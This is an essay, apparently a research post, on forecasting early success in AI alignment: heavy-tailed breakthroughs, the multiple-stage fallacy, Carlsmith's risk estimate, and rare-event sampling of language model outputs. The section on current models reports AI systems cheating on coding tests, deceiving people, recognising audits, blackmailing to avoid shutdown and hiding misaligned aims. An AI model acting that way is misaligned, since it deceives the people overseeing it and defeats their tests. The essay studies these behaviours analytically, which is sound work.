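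The point model has no probabilities, but we could add them by making assumptions about the tails of each pillar's point distribution. If each pillar's points follow the same bell curve, a surprisingly high total will usually be split evenly, such as 33-33-34. If the points have heavy tails, the split will usually be closer to 90-5-5, and the 90 could be on any of the three pillars. When the tails differ, nearly all the large jumps will be on the pillar with the heaviest tail. For example, a Pareto quantity with α = 2 is 100 times as likely to exceed 100 as one with α = 3.

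If no pillar can supply more than 40 points, success needs all three. The model also requires a little from each pillar, because even a cheap and complete technical solution does nothing until developers adopt it. When one pillar makes a big jump, the other two stay at their ordinary levels, so 90-5-5 is realistic only if they would ordinarily supply about 5 points each.

Progress on the three pillars is probably correlated, because competent institutions and a good understanding of the risks would help with all of them. Progress on one can also make another easier. A reliable way to read an AI system's thoughts might add 60 points to technical research, and it could easily add another 60 to deployment decisions by showing everyone which systems were unsafe. A single breakthrough would then appear in the score as large gains on two pillars.

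### What dependence changes

When pillars are correlated, an even split between them can come from a common cause. Suppose each pillar's score is the sum of a shared factor and a separate one, and all the factors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Any two pillars then have a correlation of 0.5. Given an unusually high total, each pillar still contributes a third of the excess on average, but the shared factor accounts for three quarters of it. Most of the luck in a 33-33-34 success could therefore come from one thing, such as unusually competent governments.

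*On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (Foss and Richards, 2008) studies what happens to the single big jump when heavy-tailed quantities depend on one another. In one example, each quantity is the sum of a shared factor and a separate one. If the separate factors have the heavier tails, one quantity jumps alone, as it would if the quantities were independent. If the shared factor has the heavier tail, it jumps and raises all the quantities together.

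In another example, the quantities share only an unknown parameter, β, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each quantity has P(X > x) = e^(−x^β), so a smaller β means a heavier tail. If one quantity is enormous, β is probably close to 0, which makes a second enormous value more likely. The paper's integrals imply that if the first of two quantities exceeds a very high level, the second has about a 22% chance of exceeding it too, whereas for independent quantities that chance would approach zero. Among cases with at least one enormous value, about one in eight has two.

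If β cannot fall below some positive number, we again get the usual single jump, so the result depends on whether extremely heavy tails are possible. Nobody knows how large a breakthrough in alignment could be. A first enormous breakthrough would be evidence that such breakthroughs are possible, and so a reason to expect more.

In *Clustering of Large Deviations in Heavy-Tailed Moving Averages*, Wang and Samorodnitsky (2026) study processes with long memory, in which the effects of a shock fade slowly. One large shock still causes the rare event, but it can also produce a long cluster of further rare events. A string of alignment successes over several years could likewise come from a single earlier idea.

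### Which tail fits research progress

The best measurements are of how efficiently developers train language models, which is only loosely related to alignment. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced individual techniques in small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to perform equally well. Most techniques cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The large exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance to 29 at a more demanding one.

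Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of this gain. The transformer and a better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data together account for 88%. This suggests one or two large breaks, though most of the 72% rests on extrapolation, because the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of published models, attributes only about 20% of nine years of gains to the transformer.

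The logarithmic scale matters because efficiency gains multiply, so their logarithms add. The logarithm of a Pareto quantity is exponentially distributed, so factors with heavy tails can have logarithms with light tails. If there are eight independent exponential contributions, the largest supplies 34% of the total on average, and at least 72% in only about one in 900 cases. The higher estimate for the transformer would therefore suggest a tail heavier than exponential even on the logarithmic scale, while the lower estimate would not. The result also depends on how the gains are grouped, since with three contributions instead of eight, the largest supplies at least 72% in nearly a quarter of cases.

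*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in the pretraining of the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The list shows that modern systems combine many ideas, which gives an impression of many small gains, but it does not show whether a few of those ideas produced most of the improvement.

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied a much wider range of problems, analysing 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine fields. The tasks included 385 from AI and others from superconductor research and Formula 1 racing. In every field, records came in bursts with long gaps between them, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take. Yin and Wang reproduced these patterns with a model in which people occasionally try something wholly new but otherwise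 refine the best existing solution one component at a time.

This fits a mix of the two, in which a rare new approach makes a series of small improvements possible. However, the heavy tails Yin and Wang found are in the number of attempts between records, not in the size of the improvements, so long waits followed by small gains would produce the same pattern.

These studies make it plausible that a few contributions matter far more than the rest, but they cannot establish how heavy the tail of the distribution is. One decade of language models contains very few large breaks, and the two estimates for the most important one differ by more than a factor of three. Alignment research also has no agreed unit comparable to computing power for adding up contributions. A worldwide pause in AI development has never happened, so there is no record of how much one would contribute.

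## Chains of steps that share a hidden difficulty

Smaller steps towards solving alignment, like one enormous breakthrough, can be a reason to expect further progress. An early success will probably require several such steps. If they all depend on how hard the problem is, completing the first few makes completing the rest more likely. A forecaster who ignores this can make success look many times less likely than it is.

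### Three milestones

Suppose that early success requires three milestones and that, as in the example of the three pathways, alignment has a one in ten chance of being easy. Researchers reach each milestone with probability 0.8 if alignment is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. Nobody can see the difficulty directly, and the milestones are independent for a given difficulty.

Before any news arrives, each milestone has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Multiplying three of these together gives 0.5%, but that treats the milestones as if they had nothing in common. The correct calculation handles easy and hard worlds separately and then adds them:

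P(all three) = 0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0512 + 0.0009 = 0.0521

The answer is 5.2%, more than ten times the first figure. Reaching a milestone is eight times as likely if the problem is easy, so by Bayes' rule each success multiplies the odds that the problem is easy by eight.

| Milestones reached | Odds, easy : hard | Probability of an easy problem | Chance of reaching the next |
|---|---|---|---|
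| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 8 : 9 | 47% | 43% |
| 2 | 64 : 9 | 88% | 71% |
| 3 | 512 : 9 | 98% | |

The last column holds the numbers to multiply, and 0.17 × 0.43 × 0.71 is again 5.2%. The third number is as high as 71% because it applies only in worlds where researchers have already reached two milestones, and most of those worlds are easy ones. It may still be hard to write down for someone who starts out thinking that each milestone is unlikely.

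Longer chains make the error worse. With six milestones, multiplying the 0.17s gives about 1 in 41,000, while the correct figure is 2.6%. An extreme case is a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance that 100 beans drawn from it are all blue is one third, because the first bean determines the colour of the rest. Multiplying the one-third chances for each of the 100 beans gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ instead.

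### The multiple-stage fallacy

The multiple-stage fallacy is underestimating an event's probability by splitting it into steps and failing to assume, at each step, that the earlier ones succeeded. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

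Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that 2% may still have been a fair forecast in 2015. A hidden factor could make a low forecast at the start consistent with a high one later. Suppose there was a 4% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, and that otherwise his chance at each stage was only 20%. His chance of the nomination is then 2.1% at the start and 77% after four stages. On this account, Silver's mistake was to imagine Trump entering the last two stages no stronger than he seemed in August 2015, when only a much stronger candidate was likely to get that far.

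Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule is not enough, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Even seeing one may not be enough if nobody has decided beforehand what it would mean. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that observers could have recognised Trump as a serious contender between July 2015 and January 2016, and that his nomination was nearly inevitable by early February. Silver later accepted that his site had made a mistake and had not merely been unlucky. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he explained that the early forecasts did not come from a statistical model.

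Yudkowsky also argues that people forget an outcome may have other routes, so that some of the listed steps are unnecessary. Trump never had to pass Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, because he had already won enough delegates. Yudkowsky adds that people prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can push a total towards zero by listing more steps, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so. If an event with a true probability of 90% is split into 24 steps, giving each step a confident-sounding 95% produces a total of only 29%. To give 90%, the steps must average 99.6%, and few people would assign 24 probabilities that high.

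### Is the method to blame?

Yudkowsky says that he has never reasoned in this way and advises others not to. That goes further than his own diagnosis supports. The multiplication follows from the chain rule, which holds for any events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Because the rule is a theorem, a wrong answer must come from wrong inputs or from mistaking the probability of one route to an outcome for the probability of the outcome itself. In the jelly-bean example, the rule gives the right answer when the inputs are 1/3 for the first bean and 1 for each of the other 99.

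Yudkowsky most harshly criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used about 30 steps to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his figures had been conditional all along. For example, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics organisation would go out of business given that society had not collapsed. He said he had also looked for other ways cryonics could work and found none that mattered. He denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had passed a threshold he had set beforehand.

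Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine a string of surprising successes as vividly as if one had seen them. A comment under Yudkowsky's post illustrates this with cryonics. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that his body would be frozen and stay frozen without mishap. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later failures less likely. To account for this properly, Kaufman would have had to think of the explanation first and then revise about 30 numbers accordingly.

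In defence of the method, Kaufman points to businesses that estimate how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, which works much better than guessing the total. But a business can usually count how many of the people who completed one step went on to complete the next, so it gets conditional figures without having to imagine that the earlier steps succeeded. Nobody has such counts for a future that will happen only once. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled in a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page that the top forecasters used this method all the time. This is better support, because those forecasters were predicting one-off events and had good records.

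### Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

The best-known target of this criticism in AI safety is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and at first got about 5%.

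Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objected that Carlsmith's answer of 5% depended too much on the multi-step format. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had used both a six-step and a three-step version, and 5% lies between those two numbers. Soares also argued that a world that has already passed one or two surprising steps probably contains "some underlying force" that makes the later ones likely too.

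Carlsmith later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the aggregate of their answers from May 2023.

| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
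| Aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some cause enormous damage by seeking power | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| They disempower humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 69% | 1% |

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do need many things to go a certain way. The prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark eats you, just after you win the lottery, deserves a tiny probability, and breaking it into parts shows why. If a hidden factor connects the steps, he suggests making it a separate premise. In the Trump case, one would first estimate the probability that Trump was a very effective campaigner, then estimate the probability of each stage with and without that assumption. The milestone calculation treats the difficulty of alignment the same way.

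The hidden factor in Carlsmith's chain is less clear. He suggested a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, general civilisational incompetence, or Yudkowsky being "right about stuff". He saw little connection in the world itself between how easy alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives. But the factor linking the steps can also lie in the forecaster's outlook. If a pessimist's first four predictions come true, the fifth deserves more trust even if the five events have no common cause, because the pessimist's record suggests that their way of making predictions works.

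The people who assessed Carlsmith's premises show signs of such shared outlooks. Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too, with positive correlations for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, though there were too few reviewers to draw strong conclusions. The superforecasters' probabilities for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. Aggregated probabilities need not multiply to the overall estimate, but we would expect a gap in this direction if some people gave high answers throughout and others gave low ones.

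The charge explains only part of the disagreement. Soares tried both formats and got 77% from three steps and 69% from six, so the number of steps made little difference for him. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5% comes from two premises: that alignment is much harder than building attractive misaligned systems, and that misaligned systems which do great damage will go on to disempower humanity. Their disagreement over those two premises is about AI itself. The superforecasters had answered a question about the multiple-stage fallacy, and they still gave much lower figures than Carlsmith for the last three premises.

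Carlsmith accepted that his 5% was a lower bound, since catastrophe could come by other routes, but he did not think those routes accounted for more than about half of the risk. On that view, including them would at most roughly double his figure. His report now gives an overall probability of more than 10%. The charge therefore seems right that the 5% was too precise, and probably right that it was too low, but it does not bring the estimate close to 77% without Soares's other beliefs.

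Soares also applied the method to survival. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. The numbers are not his own, but they show that an outcome tends to look unlikely when it is described as a list of requirements. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, so the real argument would be about whether they are necessary. Any account of early success as a series of required steps is likely to face the same objection.

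### Lists of alternatives

A chain of steps towards catastrophe is also a list of ways to avoid it, because survival requires only one step to fail. Giving each way a middling probability of working pushes up the overall probability of survival. For example, if six independent ways each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63/64.

Adding the chances of several alternatives overestimates the chance that at least one succeeds, and a shared hidden difficulty makes the overestimate worse. Suppose three research methods each have a 17% chance of solving alignment (80% in easy worlds and 10% in hard ones, as with the milestones), and any one of them would be enough. Adding the chances gives 51%, and treating the methods as independent gives 43%. The correct answer is 34%, because the methods tend to fail together in hard worlds. Compared with independence, a shared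 difficulty therefore makes it more likely that every step in a chain succeeds, but less likely that at least one of several alternatives does.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used five steps to estimate a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training aligns them, 70% that better methods work if it does not, 60% that people shut the systems down after near misses, and 20% that superintelligence could not overpower humanity anyway. Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused him of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this and said that at each step he explicitly assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms answered that people can say they are making this assumption without making it.

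The two 70% figures show how much this could affect the estimate. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than people had hoped, so better methods are also less likely to work. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the problem is easy and each approach works 90% of the time, and a 25% chance that it is hard and each works 10% of the time. Each approach then has a 70% chance of working on its own. But once ordinary training has failed, the chance that better methods work is only 30%, and using that figure raises the risk from 2.6% to 6.0%. The second 70% therefore needs a justification. One possibility is that researchers would design the better methods after seeing what went wrong. Bentham's Bulldog also mentions "considerable uncertainty" about each step, but that does not justify the figure.

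Harms gives an example of the same carelessness leading to a high estimate of danger. Someone who knows little about any particular year might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance of extinction over the whole period. Yet a civilisation that had lived safely alongside superintelligence until 2092 would have excellent prospects for 2093.

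### Luck, effort and an easy problem

After three milestones, the probability that the problem was easy was 98%, but luck was the only other explanation in that example. A real success might also come from an unusually large effort. Once the success has happened, evidence for one of these explanations makes the others less probable, even if they were independent beforehand, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

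Suppose alignment has a 10% chance of being easy and, independently, a major research effort has a 20% chance of happening. The other numbers are again only illustrative.

| World | Prior | Chance of success | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, major effort | 0.02 | 0.95 | 12.5% |
| Easy problem, ordinary effort | 0.08 | 0.80 | 42.3% |
| Hard problem, major effort | 0.18 | 0.30 | 35.7% |
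| Hard problem, ordinary effort | 0.72 | 0.02 | 9.5% |

Success raises the probability of an easy problem from 10% to 55%, and that of a major effort from 20% to 48%. The probability that the problem was easy then falls to 26% if we learn that the effort was major, because the effort already explains much of the success, and rises to 82% if we learn that the effort was ordinary. The bottom row is success by luck, the kind the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky imagined in a story. It makes up about a tenth of all successes, but it is the only explanation left if we learn that the problem was hard and the effort ordinary.

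An easy problem and a major effort are competing explanations for a success because each can partly replace the other. A major effort makes success fifteen times as likely on a hard problem but barely more likely on an easy one. If it multiplied the chance of success by the same factor in both cases, then once we knew about the success, learning about the effort would not change our estimate of the difficulty. So before crediting a success to an easy problem, it helps to ask how much work went into it and whether that much work would have been enough on a hard problem.

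### What current models' good behaviour shows

The dispute about current AI models also involves competing explanations. Most of these models behave well most of the time. That could be because alignment is easy, because developers worked hard on the faults they test for, because the models are too weak to do much harm, or because they recognise tests and behave better in them.

Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic audits that Leike describes in *Alignment is not solved*. In these audits, one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, models improved a great deal over six months of 2025. Leike had been nervous earlier that year because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks, were cheating on coding tests and deceiving people. He considered whether the newer models had merely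 learned to recognise audits. His team found and removed training data that had made one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, much more aware of being in a test. The finished model was less aware of tests and also behaved better, so test recognition probably explains only a small part of that model's improvement.

Effort is harder to rule out as the explanation for a success. Anthropic wrote training material to counter harmful behaviour by AI agents, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and the rate of such behaviour in its tests fell to nearly zero. The success of such a simple remedy is some evidence that the problem is easy. But the training is also an obvious cause of the low rate, and the rate is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought to train against.

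Harms thinks that no existing AI is aligned and that models mostly look friendly because they cannot yet do real harm. *Alignment will happen by default* replies that models too weak to take over the world should also be too weak to keep such plans out of their written reasoning, and nobody has seen any there. This is a good reply, because the weakness that can explain models' harmless actions does not explain their harmless thoughts. It will become less convincing as models get better at concealment, and in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* Hubinger reports that some already try to hide misaligned aims, though not yet very well.

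In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, complained that some people want to learn from failures of alignment but not from successes. Many of them became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved strangely in public, so he argued that they should become less worried when later chatbots do not. Bayes' rule supports this argument, because if an observation would raise the probability of a hypothesis, failing to make that observation must lower it.

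But the two changes need not be the same size. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of alarming behaviour if alignment is hard and a 1% chance if it is easy. Seeing one alarming model multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by five, while seeing one well-behaved model reduces them by only about 4%. It would take about 39 well-behaved models to cancel out one alarming one, even if each counted as separate evidence. People who react strongly to failures and mildly to successes may therefore be reasoning correctly, provided they do react to the successes.

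Hubinger did react to them, but only where he thought they were relevant. He had earlier put the chance that training models to predict text would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment at 5–10%. He lowered this to 1–5% after years of larger models showed no sign of it. He remained most worried about training AI systems to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a company, because this could reward them for gathering power and resources. He had given such training a 20–25% chance of proving catastrophic, and in late 2025 he wrote that developers had done too little of it for good behaviour to count as evidence about it. He said the misaligned characters that models had adopted so far were all easy to detect, so researchers had met only the easy version of the problem. Leike, who is more optimistic, agreed in early 2026 that developers were still working "on easy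 mode".

Others have revised their estimates much further. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. At the midpoints of these ranges, this corresponds to seeing evidence about twelve times as likely if humanity survives as if it does not. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes the same trend Dalrymple saw, in which more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but judges that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes.

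Hubinger and Dalrymple differ on how much more likely success is if the whole problem is easy. In the milestone example, success was eight times as likely if the problem was easy, so reaching the milestone raised the probability of an easy problem from 10% to 47%. Suppose instead that, for models whose work people can check, researchers succeed at alignment 90% of the time if the whole problem is easy and 60% of the time if it is hard. Success is then only 1.5 times as likely if the problem is easy, and it raises the probability from 10% to 14%. Hubinger's argument implies a similarly small ratio for the most dangerous systems, while Dalrymple's revision implies a large one. The small ratio seems better supported, since the methods that work now depend heavily on people being able to see what a model has done.

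Stronger evidence would have to come from tests that researchers would probably fail if alignment were hard. Hubinger proposes creating such tests by training models on long-term goals until they become misaligned in ways researchers already know about, then checking whether other methods can find and correct the misalignment. If alignment were hard, success on these tests would be much more surprising than another year of chatbots behaving politely.

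## How to sample rare outcomes by computer

The three milestones were simple enough to work out by hand, but a model of AI development with dozens of uncertain events a year is too complex for that. The usual approach is to run the model on a computer many times and keep the runs that end in success. The fraction kept estimates the probability of success, and the kept runs are a sample of the ways success happens. This method conditions on success directly, by discarding every run that fails, so when success is rare it discards nearly all the runs.

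### The cost of plain simulation

If an event has a small probability p, about Np of N independent runs will contain it, give or take √(Np), so the relative error in the estimate of p is about 1/√(Np). Reducing that error to 10% requires Np = 100, or 100/p runs. For a one-in-a-million event, that is 100 million runs, and halving the error takes four times as many.

The probability of getting at least 70 heads in 100 tosses is 0.000039, so it takes about 2.5 million runs to see this happen about 100 times. Touchette gives 1/p as a rough minimum number of runs for seeing an event of probability p even once, and with 1/p runs there is still a 37% chance of missing it. For a large deviation, 1/p grows exponentially with n, which here is the number of tosses.

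Early success is much less rare. With the illustrative probability of 2.7%, about 3,600 runs give a 10% error. A simple program can easily do that many, but it is a lot if somebody has to write each run as a scenario. The less likely pathways need even more runs. A hard problem solved without a pause made up only 0.17% of all worlds, so estimating its probability equally well would take about 59,000 runs.

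### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of a history x in the original model. We choose another distribution, q(x), in which the event happens often, and draw N histories from it. Each history that contains the event gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), and each of the others gets zero. The estimate is the average weight:

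P(event) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the sampled histories that contain the event

A history that is a thousand times too common in the sample counts for a thousandth as much, so the estimate is right on average. This holds for any q that gives some probability to every history in the event.

For the 70-heads event, we can toss the tilted coin from the section on large deviations, which lands heads 70% of the time. A particular sequence with h heads has probability 0.5¹⁰⁰ with the fair coin and 0.7^h × 0.3^(100−h) with the tilted one. The weight is the first probability divided by the second, which is 0.000267 for a sequence with 70 heads. Each further head divides the weight by 7/3, so a sequence with 72 heads gets 0.000049. A sequence with 68 heads gets zero because it has fewer than 70. About 390 runs are enough for a 10% error, about 6,500 times fewer than with the fair coin.

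The runs also show what the event typically looks like, as long as we apply the weights. Of the tilted runs with at least 70 heads, only 16% have exactly 70. After weighting, the share is 59%, which is correct for a fair coin. Without the weights, we would wrongly conclude that the event usually involves several more than 70 heads.

The best q is the original distribution conditioned on the event. Every run would then contain the event and carry the same weight, equal to the probability we want, so a single run would give the exact answer. But as Touchette points out, writing down this distribution requires already knowing that probability. A good tilt is a usable approximation to the conditioned distribution.

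### How the weights can mislead

Making the event as common as possible is a mistake, as other tilted coins show.

| Chance of heads in the simulation | Runs with at least 70 heads | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (plain simulation) | 0.004% | 2.5 million |
| 60% | 2.5% | 4,700 |
| 70% | 55% | 390 |
| 80% | 99.4% | 7,400 |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 2 billion |

With the 90% coin, almost every run contains the event, but the simulation needs about 800 times as many runs as one with a fair coin. Most of the event's true probability belongs to sequences with exactly 70 heads. The 90% coin produces such a sequence about once in 54 million runs, with a weight of about 1,260. Until then, the runs produce only sequences with far too many heads, which have tiny weights. A typical estimate from 1,000 runs is about 10,000 times too low, and most of it comes from the one or two runs with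 the fewest heads.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes how, in general, a simulation with too few runs in effect estimates the probability of only the part of the event that it has had enough runs to reach. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the relative entropy between the conditioned distribution and the one used for sampling. The paper also warns that the usual check, how much the weighted samples vary, can look reassuring while the estimate is far too low, because no samples with huge weights have turned up yet.

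Tilting a simulation toward one pathway can miss another entirely. Suppose the event is at least 70 heads or at least 70 tails. Its probability is 0.000079, half of it from tails. The coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives at least 70 tails about once in five quadrillion runs. In practice, the simulation's estimate would be half the correct probability, with a small apparent error. Every history it returned would have mostly heads, so the results would show only one of the two equally likely ways the event can happen.

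We can fix this by mixing the tilts. Before each run, we choose at random between a coin that favours heads and one that favours tails, and we use the average of their distributions as q in the weights. About 390 runs are then enough again. But this works only if we know that both pathways exist, and a list of pathways to an early success may well be incomplete.

Even a well-chosen tilt loses some accuracy as the event gets rarer. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, study systems under weak noise, where the standard method shifts the simulation toward the single most probable path to the event. They show that with a fixed number of runs, the relative error doubles each time the noise becomes sixteen times weaker. This growth is slow compared with the fall in the event's probability, and they remove it by also accounting for the shape of the region around the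 path. They add that the method can do worse than plain simulation if the chosen path does not dominate.

### Splitting

Splitting keeps the model's probabilities the same and changes which runs are continued. The modeler sets several levels of progress, the last of which is the event itself, then starts many runs and stops each one when it reaches the first level or fails. Copies of the runs that reached the level replace those that failed, and each copy continues toward the second level with its own random draws. This repeats up to the last level. Multiplying the fractions of runs that reached each level estimates the probability of the event.

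Suppose an event with a probability of one in a million has six levels, and a run has a one in ten chance of reaching each level from the one before. If all runs at the same level have the same chance of going on to reach the event, 5,400 runs per level give a relative error of about 10%. This takes 32,400 partial runs, compared with 100 million full runs for the same accuracy without levels.

The three milestones can serve as levels. The simulation starts with 1,000 worlds, of which 100 have an easy alignment problem and 900 a hard one. About 80 of the easy worlds and 90 of the hard ones reach the first milestone, or 17% of the total. Copying these at random until there are 1,000 again gives about 471 easy worlds and 529 hard ones. Of these, 43% reach the second milestone, and after another round of copying, 71% reach the third. The product of the three percentages is 5.2%, as before, and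 98% of the worlds left at the end have an easy problem.

Splitting avoids the multiple-stage fallacy because the simulation calculates each fraction only among worlds that passed the earlier milestones. Worlds where the problem is easy become more common among those that remain, and the fractions reflect this without anyone having to adjust for it.

But copying cannot create a kind of world that was missing at the start. If we begin with 20 worlds, there is a 12% chance that none has an easy problem. In that case, every copy has a hard problem, and the estimate averages 0.1%, about fifty times too low. The final runs may also all descend from one or two early ones, so a hundred successful runs can contain very little independent evidence about how success begins.

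The choice of levels matters just as much. Measuring progress by how many smaller alignment problems researchers have solved works if success comes from many small gains. But if success comes from one large breakthrough, the worlds about to have it look no different from the rest, and the simulation discards most of them. It can also easily discard worlds in which governments halt AI development for a long time, because these may show slow progress on this measure for years.

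Huber and Kim introduced weighted ensembles, a gentler form of splitting, in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind together. Liu, Didier and colleagues adapted the method to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Each run has a weight, and the weights sum to one. At set checkpoints, the program sorts the runs into groups with similar prospects, then copies or removes runs until each group has about the same number. The resulting runs in each group share the group's total weight equally, so the total probability stays the same.

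For example, suppose 100 runs have a weight of 0.01 each, and 96 look ordinary while 4 look promising. After the checkpoint there are 50 of each, so each ordinary run has a weight of 0.0192 and each promising one 0.0008. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the final runs that contain it. This estimate is right on average however the runs are grouped, because some runs from unpromising groups always survive and carry more weight. However, poor grouping makes the estimate vary more each time the procedure is repeated.

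### Rare outputs of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A completed text is therefore a history with a known probability, and the methods above apply to it directly. Developers care about rare outputs because a harmful answer that never appeared in testing may appear daily once millions of people use the model.

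Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, did early work on a narrower problem, in which the rare event is a single unlikely token and the prompt is random. According to Liu and colleagues, one of Wu and Hilton's methods was importance sampling over prompts, which favored those that made the token more likely. Another extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts to the extreme cases. Later researchers have mostly fixed the prompt and studied how often a whole completion has some rare property.

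Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied tilting to an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They gave it the start of a story about a rhinoceros and had it write 100 more tokens. Among other things, they asked how often the result would be very hard to read, as measured by a standard index based on word and sentence length. A children's story should score low, so a high score stands in for unwanted behaviour.

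They could not draw from the tilted distribution directly, so they used a method from chemistry called transition path sampling. It starts with a finished text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The new text replaces the old one if its score is higher, and otherwise with probability e^(k × the change in score), where a larger k means a stronger tilt. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the method needs only the texts.

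In one example from a talk, Dorman and colleagues tilt completions of "The sky is" toward complicated text. A version that calls the sky blue, radiant and dazzling scores 2.26. The model then proposes replacing "dazzling" with "cloudy", which lowers the score to 0.91. This change has an 87% chance of being accepted, but the random draw results in a rejection, so the text stays the same. After enough steps, the texts visited follow the tilted distribution.

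Dorman and colleagues raised the tilt in ten stages in each direction. They ran several parallel chains for 40,000 steps each per stage and discarded stages where the chains disagreed. They combined the remaining stages with 200,000 ordinary samples to recover the original probabilities. For comparison, they generated 4.2 million ordinary completions, using the same total of about 400 million tokens. These included few or no examples of the most extreme scores, while the tilted runs covered the whole range.

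They estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁴ samples to see such a text even once, so in the talk they put the gain over direct sampling at a factor of 100 million. This factor measures how far into the tail the method reaches, not how precise the estimates are. When they doubled the length of the runs, some estimates in the far tail changed by almost their own size, so those are probably accurate only to an order of magnitude.

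Strongly tilted chains also tended to get stuck. Once a chain reaches a text with an extreme score, it rarely accepts a new ending, because most new endings are ordinary. The opening hardly ever changes, because rewriting from an early point discards nearly everything that made the text extreme. The method also needs a score that can rise gradually. If the score only marks a text as safe or unsafe, the tilt has no effect until an unsafe text appears by chance.

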